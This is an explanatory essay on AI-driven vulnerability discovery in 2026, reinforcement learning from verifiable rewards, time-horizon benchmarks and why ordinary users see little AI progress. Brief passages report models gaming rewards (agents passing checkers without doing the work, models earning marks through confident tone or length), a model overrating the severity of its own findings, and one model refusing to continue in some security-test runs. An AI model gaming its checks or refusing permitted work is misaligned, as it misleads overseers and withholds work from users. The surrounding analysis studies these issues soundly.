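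Cataloguing can't account for the autumn increase in entries. By mid-November 2026, the list had gained about 56,000 more entries that year than it had by the same date in 2025, assuming 2025's entries arrived evenly. If GitHub's and VulnCheck's spring increases had continued, they would together account for about 11,000 of those additional entries.

Several other causes probably contributed:

- More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so more flaws get one. This makes the list longer without anyone finding anything new.
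- A few vendors have very many flaws. Google's researchers noted that a handful, including the router maker Totolink and the database company Oracle, accounted for many of the year's disclosures.
- People are looking harder. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) observes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention.

The last of these is hard to separate from the effect of AI. A volunteer who had never audited a small library may do it now because an agent reduces the work. The concentration among a few vendors is also ambiguous, since one person using an agent on a neglected product could produce that pattern.

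The best evidence that AI is contributing to the rise in discovered flaws comes from large, established software makers. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026) summarises a VulnCheck analysis from mid-May, when CVE counts were up 563% on the previous year for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers 21 prominent organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. It reports that they published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Another version of the analysis (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the June figure at about 1,550. Most of these organisations had issued their own CVE numbers for years, so new issuers can't explain the jump. Emberson considers easier discovery "almost certainly" part of the cause,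 but does not rule out others.

Epoch AI's figures are also evidence that AI has added more than minor flaws to the list, although many of the new entries are minor. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) found that the share of CVEs rated critical had roughly halved while the total grew. Gamblin expected only 0.6% of GitHub's new entries to need urgent action, meaning that attackers were already using the flaw or had an estimated chance above 10% of doing so. Thousands of minor entries from GitHub can lower the share of serious flaws even while their number rises at Microsoft or Google.

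On this evidence, cataloguing drove most of the increase up to April, and AI was probably the largest cause of the increase after that. The claim about AI is less certain, because it rests on the timing and on the other known causes not fully explaining the later increase. Nobody has asked the finders of a random sample of the year's CVEs how they found them.

### Candidates that nobody has checked

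The CVE list also omits many possible flaws that AI has reported but no person has examined. Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, which began in February 2026. *Claude нашёл 23000 потенциальных уязвимостей. Люди успели проверить меньше 2000* (Antipov, 2026) gives the totals as of May, and *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (Cornelißen and EconoTimes, 2026) gives them as of November.

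| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of candidate flaws waiting for review rose from about 21,000 in May to about 31,600 in November, even though the reviewers more than tripled their output. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

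If reviewers started with the most serious or convincing reports, as they did in Anthropic's earlier process, the 94% validity rate cannot be applied to all the reports to conclude that Anthropic has found more than 35,000 real flaws. "Valid" is also a generous label because, as Cornelißen explains, it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. The severity ratings are doubtful too. In an analysis he cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The paid contractors in Anthropic's own comparison had agreed with the model far more often.

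VulnCheck draws a much harsher conclusion from the same records, comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calling the result a "staggering failure". The 217 are only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Maintainers also can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and they had patched about 12% of the 5,087 they had received. That share is still low, but some reports were recent, and review is at least as much of a bottleneck as repair.

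The same shortage of people affects the whole CVE list. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that the published count often dips because people were on holiday or ill. Some work never reaches the list. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company counts these separately from its open-source findings.

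### Why a better tool can lead to falling counts

Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 flaws that researchers could find with current methods. Each month, researchers find 5% of them, or 50, and programmers add 50 new ones, so the number left to find stays at 1,000.

Now a new tool raises the share to 20%. In the first month researchers find 200 flaws, leaving 800. Programmers add 50, which brings the stock to 850, so researchers find 170 the next month and 146 the month after. In general, *t* months after the first, they find 50 + 150 × 0.8^*t* flaws, so the excess over 50 halves about every three months. Eventually they find 50 a month again, as they did with the old tool, because in the long run nobody can find more flaws than programmers create. But the stock has settled at 250 instead of 1,000, so the software is much safer. The tool is as good as ever, even though a chart of monthly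 finds would look as if interest in it had faded.

Published counts would follow a different path because people have to check each find. The next table assumes they can check and publish 100 a month.

| Month | Findable flaws | Found | Published | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 850 | 170 | 100 | 170 |
| 3 | 730 | 146 | 100 | 216 |
| 4 | 634 | 127 | 100 | 243 |
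| 5 | 557 | 111 | 100 | 254 |
| 6 | 496 | 99 | 100 | 253 |

Discoveries fall by half within six months, but the published count stays at 100 for 14 months, until the queue of unpublished flaws is empty. The CVE list therefore never shows the peak in discoveries.

The real count rose month after month in 2026, but it doesn't do so in either version. The count keeps rising only if something continues to change after the tool arrives. Adoption may be gradual. If the share found rises to 10%, then 15%, then 20%, the monthly finds go from 50 to 100, 143 and 172 before they start to fall. Reviewers may also get faster, which would release more of the queue.

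A stronger model can also find flaws that earlier models could not. If one arrived in month 4 and made another 500 flaws findable, 227 would be found that month, more than at the first peak. This seems to have happened with Firefox, where a stronger model found 271 more flaws after Opus 4.6 had already searched the code, although the second search may also have been larger.

Talos argues that there is "only so much code," which is the stock model put into words. It reasons that most of the new vulnerabilities come from old code, which is finite. When new types of bug were discovered in the past, vulnerability counts also spiked and then subsided. Talos therefore expects the counts to level off and decline once developers have cleared the backlog and check new code with AI as they write it.

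The model supports that forecast only if tools bring new flaws within reach more slowly than developers fix old ones, and programmers don't create flaws faster than before. If AI-assisted programming doubled the number of new flaws to 100 a month, the number found would settle at 100 a month, twice the old level. Talos is probably right that discoveries will eventually decline, because the stock of old flaws is finite, but its argument includes no date. Microsoft's figures show no sign of a peak, as October's release was 45% larger than September's.

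Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, describe a method from wildlife biology for estimating how many flaws are left. Two teams search in turn with equal effort, and each removes the flaws it finds. If the first team finds *n*₁ flaws and the second finds *n*₂, there were originally about *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂). If the teams find 80 and then 60, the estimate is 320 original flaws.

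The formula works in the stock model as long as programmers add no new flaws. Finding 200 flaws and then 160 gives an estimate of exactly 1,000. If programmers add 50 flaws a month, the second count is 170 and the estimate rises to 1,333. For Microsoft's September and October releases, the formula gives a negative number of flaws. This means only that the two months were not equal searches of a shrinking stock, so their counts can't be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Aggarwal and Singh think it is probably safe to say that vulnerabilities were always dense, but their example of AI finding 800 flaws and then 720 is hypothetical. They also cite the Firefox exploit test, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were working on the same flaws in that test, so the comparison doesn't show how many flaws exist.

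Duplicates may be a better guide, because when separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, they are probably running out of flaws they can find. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. It attributes the increase to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it. Under either explanation, other people are finding the same flaws. But Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some of the increase may be older duplicates that were recorded late.

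On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its kernel, said that developers working on one part of the kernel, BPF, were now fixing bugs faster than new reports arrived. He thought that most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation "may" be starting to improve, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026).

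Torvalds was comparing fixes with reports, which corresponds to the "waiting" column of the table. This is a weaker claim than saying that discoveries have peaked. With a fixed number of people making repairs, the queue starts to shrink only after discoveries have been falling for months, so a shrinking queue would also show that discoveries had fallen. But the kernel's capacity to fix bugs has changed. Torvalds said that AI had driven much of the recent repair work, and faster repairs can shrink a queue even while reports are still increasing.

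## Why training improves checkable tasks fastest

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge and lets it imitate most kinds of writing. But text mostly records finished work and leaves out the false starts, so in a later stage developers use reinforcement learning. They set the model problems, mark its attempts and adjust it towards whatever earned good marks. When a computer marks the attempts with a fixed test, researchers call this *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The method suits repairing a program, which a computer can test, far better than planning a holiday. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster at repairing programs.

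### Practice with an automatic marker

Suppose a program gets its dates wrong in leap years, and a programmer has written tests that any correct repair must pass. Training on that problem goes roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the repair several times, say eight. Because its output is partly random, the attempts differ.
2. A checker runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
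3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in above-average attempts become slightly more likely next time, and the steps in below-average attempts slightly less likely.

In a widely used version from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the calculation in step 3 is:

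advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is about 2.65, so training reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rare. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large stock of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

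Models need many attempts during training because they learn little from each one. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics contest, and a later version used about 23,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At 12,000 tokens each, eight attempts use nearly 100,000 tokens. The only feedback is whether each answer was right, with no indication of which step was wrong.

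Training on a huge number of attempts is practical only if each one can be marked very quickly. An examiner who spent 15 minutes on each of a million essays would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, and a second examiner would disagree with many of the marks. A one-second software test could check a million attempts in under 12 days on a single computer.

Companies also train models on essays and advice. Usually they ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use it to mark the first model's answers. The marks are cheap but less reliable, since the first model can learn to earn higher marks with a confident tone or extra length. Software tests have a milder form of the same problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when METR measures how well agents do on its tasks, it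 looks for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the checker without doing the work, and has people review the suspicious runs.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed as a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also proposed that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. In his account, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, and the score closely tracks real quality. Ideally, solutions can also be ranked, not just marked pass or fail.

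A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Wei also pointed out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing the checks in advance. An answer key makes a contest problem trivial to mark, and good tests make code easy to mark.

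Karpathy's *Verifiability* argues that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. For other tasks, progress has to come from imitation or from hoping, "fingers crossed", that skills generalise. A checker that worked for every subject would remove this obstacle. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have such a "universal verifier", but nothing concrete had shipped by the time The Decoder published *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* the following spring.

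"Law" is too strong a word for Wei's rule. Nobody has a unit of verifiability, so "proportional" can't mean much. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these are easy to check. But he acknowledges that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy ones. The second half of the law is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. Wei made a more testable prediction when he said that, within a few years, AI would solve any solvable problem that met all his conditions.

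Karpathy also gives money as a cause of the lead in technical work, and it could produce much the same pattern. Checkability and money also reinforce each other, because tests, answer keys and practice environments cost money to build, and a company will build them first for work that customers pay for. Separating the two causes requires a field where only one is present.

### Time horizons in different fields

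Driving is one such field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress across nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's driving software. METR estimated how long the benchmark tasks took people, then calculated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months, fast enough to grow roughly a hundredfold in the 20 months or so that the horizon for Tesla's driving software took to double once.

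Driving is the only task in the comparison that ordinary people can watch on the street, and it improved the slowest. A self-driving car would be worth a great deal, so commercial motive alone can't explain the differences. Driving can also be scored, because failures end in a crash or a person taking the wheel. But it is hard to repeat many times quickly. A developer can restart a programming task a thousand times in an afternoon but can't do that with a busy junction, except in a simulation that may leave out whatever makes the junction hard. Wei gives speed of iteration as the reason progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. However, METR used a different method for Tesla than for the benchmarks, so the gap in rates is only approximate.

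The computer-use results fit the law less well. Those benchmarks are as easy to score as the programming ones, yet models were about two years behind on them. On one of them, 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Easy scoring evidently doesn't help much until the model has some basic skill to practise with.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, as METR acknowledges, so its comparison is largely limited to checkable tasks. It covers almost none of the skills that matter in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The comparison shows that progress is uneven even among tasks a computer can mark, but it can't show how much slower progress is on other tasks.

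### The newest figures

Later measurements mostly concern software. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that by November recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

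The direction of these figures is more reliable than their size. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. For Opus 4.5 the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a researcher admitted in a note (METR, 2026) to having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The post *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models had advanced during 2025. METR's November update added much longer tasks.

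A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't undermine the gains since March 2025, when the leading model had already reached 59 minutes.

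All the tasks in METR's main software test have success criteria that a computer can check. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. In 2025 METR couldn't say whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was a fixed ratio or was widening, but Naam's analysis suggests that it is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests implied. Verifier's law predicts this, because models can practise the kind of task in the tests but can't practise much of the real work.

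Checkability doesn't explain some of the differences in performance between software tasks. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs a finished model. Yet that code should be among the easier things to check, because it either gives the right output at the required speed or doesn't. Perhaps writing it is harder than monitoring a training run. The law is also about how easily models improve, which a single set of success rates can't measure.

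### The parts of security that have no test

If the law is right, AI should be much better at security work that can be checked automatically than at work that can't.

Finding memory errors is a checkable task. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 344 known flaws, mostly memory errors, in the Linux kernel and in the engines that run web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. An agent had to produce an input that triggered each flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in the company's Codex harness, solved 58% of them, while GLM-5, a Chinese model anyone can download, solved 13, or about 4%. While building and running the test, the researchers also found a way out of Chrome's sandbox that earned a $20,000 reward from Google.

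Even here, a fixed rule can reject correct answers. Earlier tests, such as CyberGym, accept an input if it crashes the program before the patch but not after. But a good agent may reach the same flaw by a route that the patch failed to block. The input then crashes the patched version too, so the test rejects it. Lee and colleagues instead ran each input on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest one, then had a language model decide whether the evidence pointed to the right flaw. This judge accepted 97.2% of the correct inputs, and 99.1% of the inputs it accepted were correct. A model can therefore sometimes serve as the checker when a fixed rule is too crude, provided it has hard evidence to go on.

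Many flaws in web applications don't cause a crash. If a shop's website lets one customer read another's orders, the program runs normally, and only someone who knows what it should allow can recognize the fault. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five realistic web applications with 118 known flaws and asked general-purpose models to find them without seeing the code. The models found 4 to 8% of the flaws, or 10 to 19% when given a browser and professional testing tools. In a separate test, the models read individual functions to judge whether each was vulnerable, and wrongly flagged 15 to 46% of the harmless ones.

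Anthropic's process, by contrast, had a low rate of false alarms, and it required each report to include an input that set off a detector. But the missing detector was one of several differences. The source code was hidden, which makes any search harder, and GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three runs out of five. When the researchers gave agents a professional's step-by-step testing procedure, detection rose above 50% per type of flaw, so a good part of the shortfall came from the harness. The researchers also work for a company that has its own security models, one of which scored best in the code-reading test.

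### Writing, advice and judgment

There are few good measurements of progress in writing or advice because someone has to mark the answers, which also makes it hard to train models on these tasks. METR's November tests of judgment are among the few that allow comparison over time. Newsroom America reported that the evaluations models designed were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that those designed by newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be low. Even so, models improved within a year at a task that has no automatic marker.

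This improvement could come from skills learned on checkable work. An agent that learned to plan, test its assumptions and notice its own errors while programming might do the same when designing an evaluation. The improvement could also come from training directly on such tasks, with humans or AIs grading the work. AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to distinguish the two explanations.

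Mathematics is a clearer example of models' skill extending beyond tasks with an answer key. According to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Contestants write proofs, which a person has to read to decide whether the argument holds. Going from numerical answers to proofs is a considerable step, but a much smaller one than going from mathematics to advising someone whether to leave a job.

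The evidence for carry-over from checkable to uncheckable tasks is encouraging but thin, and may stay that way. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That difficulty weakens the comparison between the two kinds of work. When work has no easy check, developers have little to train on and researchers have little to measure, so it is hard to tell slow progress from unmeasured progress. For example, a model could have become noticeably better at career advice over the past year without the improvement appearing on any chart.

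### Mathematics, algorithms and codes

Outside security, the most dramatic results of 2026 came from fields where a proof or an answer can be checked. Expert referees could take months to check a long mathematical proof. If the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs line by line, the check can take minutes. Volunteers did the advance work that Wei describes, spending years translating known mathematics into Lean before AI companies needed it.

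On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten, but a low success rate does little harm when there is a good way to pick out the successes.

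In a post on how Lean checks proofs, the Xena Project (2026) reported that about 45% of the 722 papers, or roughly 325, had checkable proof code. The others needed human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported. Lean rejects a proof that contains such an error, but a person can still make one when translating the problem into Lean.

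Checking therefore helps in two ways. During training, it gives the model a reward to learn from, and afterward it lets people or software sort good output from bad. Wei's example of the second use is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes many solutions to one problem, such as fitting 11 hexagons inside the smallest possible larger hexagon, then scores them and builds on the best. The system doesn't need to learn anything general, because people want only the answer to that problem. The search for vulnerabilities also uses checks to sort output. Because checks help after training too, checkable fields would keep some of their lead even if training had treated all tasks alike.

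Three weeks later OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which much of theoretical computer science depended. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition names three possibilities, at least one of which must hold. A proposed combination is easy to check, but finding one may be hard, since 100 variables allow more than 10³⁰ combinations. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed by any method must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation is an algorithm whose worst-case time grows more slowly.

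OpenAI's proof came with a version verified in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and many results showing that other problems are hard lost their support (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, built on an algorithm that one of its models had found on 16 October with no human input. The New York Times covered the news for general readers in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). But a result like this concerns how running time grows as puzzles get larger, and it need not make any program on a reader's computer faster.

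In September two people used AI coding agents to break the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Each number is the product of two large secret primes, and factoring it means finding them. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. Anyone can check these results by multiplying the two primes, unlike the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI later kept secret.

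The agents set a cryptography record by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and using machines that would have stood idle, not by discovering new mathematics. This was programming, the skill business customers pay for most readily, and the episode supports both of Karpathy's causes. Solving old problems in pure mathematics points more towards checkability because it has few obvious customers, though it may still pay indirectly, since a famous proof is good advertising. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. Banks and websites generally use 2,048-bit keys, so their customers had no reason to notice.

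### Checkable work that everyone can see

Checkable tasks can also be highly visible to the public. Board games are among the easiest tasks to check, since the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games against itself. A huge audience watched live in 2016 when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes "amount of time spent watching videos". A video service can measure that automatically for every viewer and adjust its recommendations, and viewers experience the result every day, whether or not they think of it as AI. Wei's examples include a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write. Any layperson can quickly tell whether such a site works, so the public could judge the results if agents came to build such products much faster.

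Some hidden work is hard to check. Choosing a promising research direction is a skill that only other researchers see, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Verifier's law predicts that AI will improve slowly at this, even though the work is as hidden from the public as finding kernel bugs.

Checkable tasks tend to be hidden from consumers because specialists built the checks for their own work. Programmers wrote tests because their software kept breaking. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, partly to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it and built its mathematics library. AI companies could turn these existing checks into training material at little extra cost. Nobody had written a test for a good holiday itinerary, because travellers find out whether it is good by taking the trip.

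## What ordinary users see of AI progress

Two people can use the same improved model and get very different impressions of how much it improved. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on easy tasks from 96% to 98% and on hard tasks from 10% to 60%. A casual user, who mostly wants recipes and reworded emails, gives it 95% easy tasks and 5% hard ones. The overall success rate was

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 10% = 91.7%

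with the old model, and with the new one it is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

For a specialist whose tasks are 20% easy and 80% hard, the success rate rises from 27.2% to 67.6%, a gain of about 40 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the casual user. The casual user gains less because their rate was already near its maximum, which statisticians call a *ceiling effect*.

Luck makes such a small gain even harder to see. Researchers often plan a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. By that standard, the casual user would need to try about 460 tasks with each model, and the specialist about 20. At ten tasks a week, this would take the specialist a month and the casual user almost two years, and the casual user would also have to keep an accurate record of which answers were wrong.

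The casual user's failures, however, fall from 8.3 to 3.9 per hundred tasks and the specialist's from 72.8 to 32.4, so both rates drop by slightly more than half. By this measure the casual user benefits just as much, but few people keep track of errors they no longer get.

The example depends on three doubtful assumptions: casual users ask easy questions, they keep asking the same kinds, and they can tell when an answer is wrong.

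### What people ask

The most detailed evidence on what people ask comes from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic without any researcher reading them. By June 2025, 73% of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, looking for information, or writing, while only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied.

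The share of ChatGPT requests that were technical fell from 12% to about 5% within a year. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to dedicated coding tools. If so, the people best placed to notice the largest gains were leaving the ordinary chat window. Many of them may have gone to Anthropic's Claude, where coding made up 36.9% of use, according to The Information. But when Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*, only 6% said they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. About half used no chatbot.

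These figures describe topics, and questions on a common topic can still be hard. In the same survey, one adult in five had asked a chatbot for medical advice. The question of whether two drugs are safe together can be as hard as any a programmer asks, but the person asking has no way to test the answer. Nobody has measured the share of tasks that are easy, so it could be much lower than the 95% in the example.

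The mix of tasks also changes with experience. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of kinds tried can only go up. But the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar change. In that poll, 27% of Americans said they had used AI to analyse data, up from 17% eleven months earlier.

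A user who starts attempting more hard tasks can think a better model is worse. If the casual user in the example learns to trust the new model and raises the share of hard tasks from 5% to 20%, the overall success rate falls from 91.7% with the old model to 90.4% with the new one, even though the new model is better at everything.

### Which models they meet

Many users were not using the improved models. Since late 2024 the biggest advances have come from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The OpenAI model that overtook human experts on doctoral-level science questions, one of Lovely's main examples, was a reasoning model. ChatGPT users had to pick such a model from a menu, and hardly any did.

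In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed how few ChatGPT users had been using reasoning models. The share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took this as a measure of how few people had ever switched from the default model, GPT-4o. Since these are daily figures, more people must have tried a reasoning model at some point. Even so, most of the increase came from ChatGPT starting to switch to reasoning automatically, so having to pick a model from a menu had kept many users from seeing a good part of the progress.

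Users of ChatGPT's voice mode, which people were mocking in April 2026, went longer without seeing progress. The mode had seemed impressive when it launched in the summer of 2024, but its limitations became more obvious with time, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. For example, it couldn't respond until the user stopped talking.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice model with GPT-Live, which keeps the conversation going while it passes harder questions to GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Willison (2026) had mostly given up on the old voice mode because its model was too weak to be useful for brainstorming. He found the new one very impressive and talked to it for an hour, although an early version kept interrupting to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes. People who only ever talked to ChatGPT got about two years of progress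 in one update, because OpenAI had left an old model in place even though spoken conversation didn't require it.

Many people don't choose which AI they use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, while 49% use chatbots. People who encounter AI mainly through these summaries get whatever model the search company can afford to run on an enormous number of searches.

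### The slowdown that users saw in 2025

GPT-5 convinced many people that progress had stalled. The reaction on social media was muted, and some users were confused or angry that OpenAI had removed older models they had grown attached to, according to Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025). More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged GPT-5 slightly better for some purposes and worse for others, and asked whether AI might stay roughly where it was for a while.

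Newport argued that, up to GPT-4, companies had improved their models at almost everything by making them larger and training them on more text. When this began to bring smaller gains, they turned to refining the models for particular kinds of task. Newport expected the new approach to bring higher test scores and somewhat better products, but no more large leaps.

Newport was right about the change in method but underestimated how far it would go. The next year's gains were concentrated in a few fields, as he expected, but they were very large. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, so this test now has a ceiling effect too. Six months after his post, Opus 4.6 was finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. Users who thought GPT-5 did little for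 them may well have been right, but their experience was a poor predictor of how much its successors would help programmers.

Specialists didn't always notice an improvement either. Under Newport's post, an academic in an obscure field described trying GPT-5's reasoning version at another reader's urging. The academic gave it a puzzle from work and got a confident answer with invented references, which credited the work to the person who had asked the academic the question. This is one anonymous comment, but it fits the example at the start of the section only if that field's hard tasks were not among the ones that had improved, which would mean that having hard tasks is not enough to notice progress.

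### Whether people can tell a better model from a worse one

In Chatbot Arena, a long-running public comparison of AI models, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes are used to give models ratings like those used in chess, where a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. A large crowd can therefore rank models reliably even though individual voters often prefer the weaker model's answer. Ordinary users have a harder task than these voters because ChatGPT normally gives them one answer, which they can compare only with what they remember.

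People can miss differences between AI-written texts even when they see them side by side. *What's the Difference?* (2025) showed 50 people two groups of ten short AI-written texts that differed in one systematic way. Fewer than 60% found the difference when it concerned gender, and only 25% when it concerned crops. The researchers created the difference by changing the model's instructions, not its strength, so the study shows only that people struggle to separate a real change from random variation in a model's output.

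For some kinds of writing, readers may have stopped noticing improvement long ago. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on whether a person or a model had written a news text. The participants could not reliably tell, even when the text came from a model small enough to run on a good laptop. If readers can't tell a small model's news report from a journalist's, a model a hundred times larger can't do much better on that measure. The larger model might get more facts right, but readers would have to check them to notice. People who said they knew the field did judge more accurately, which gives some support to the idea that specialists notice more.

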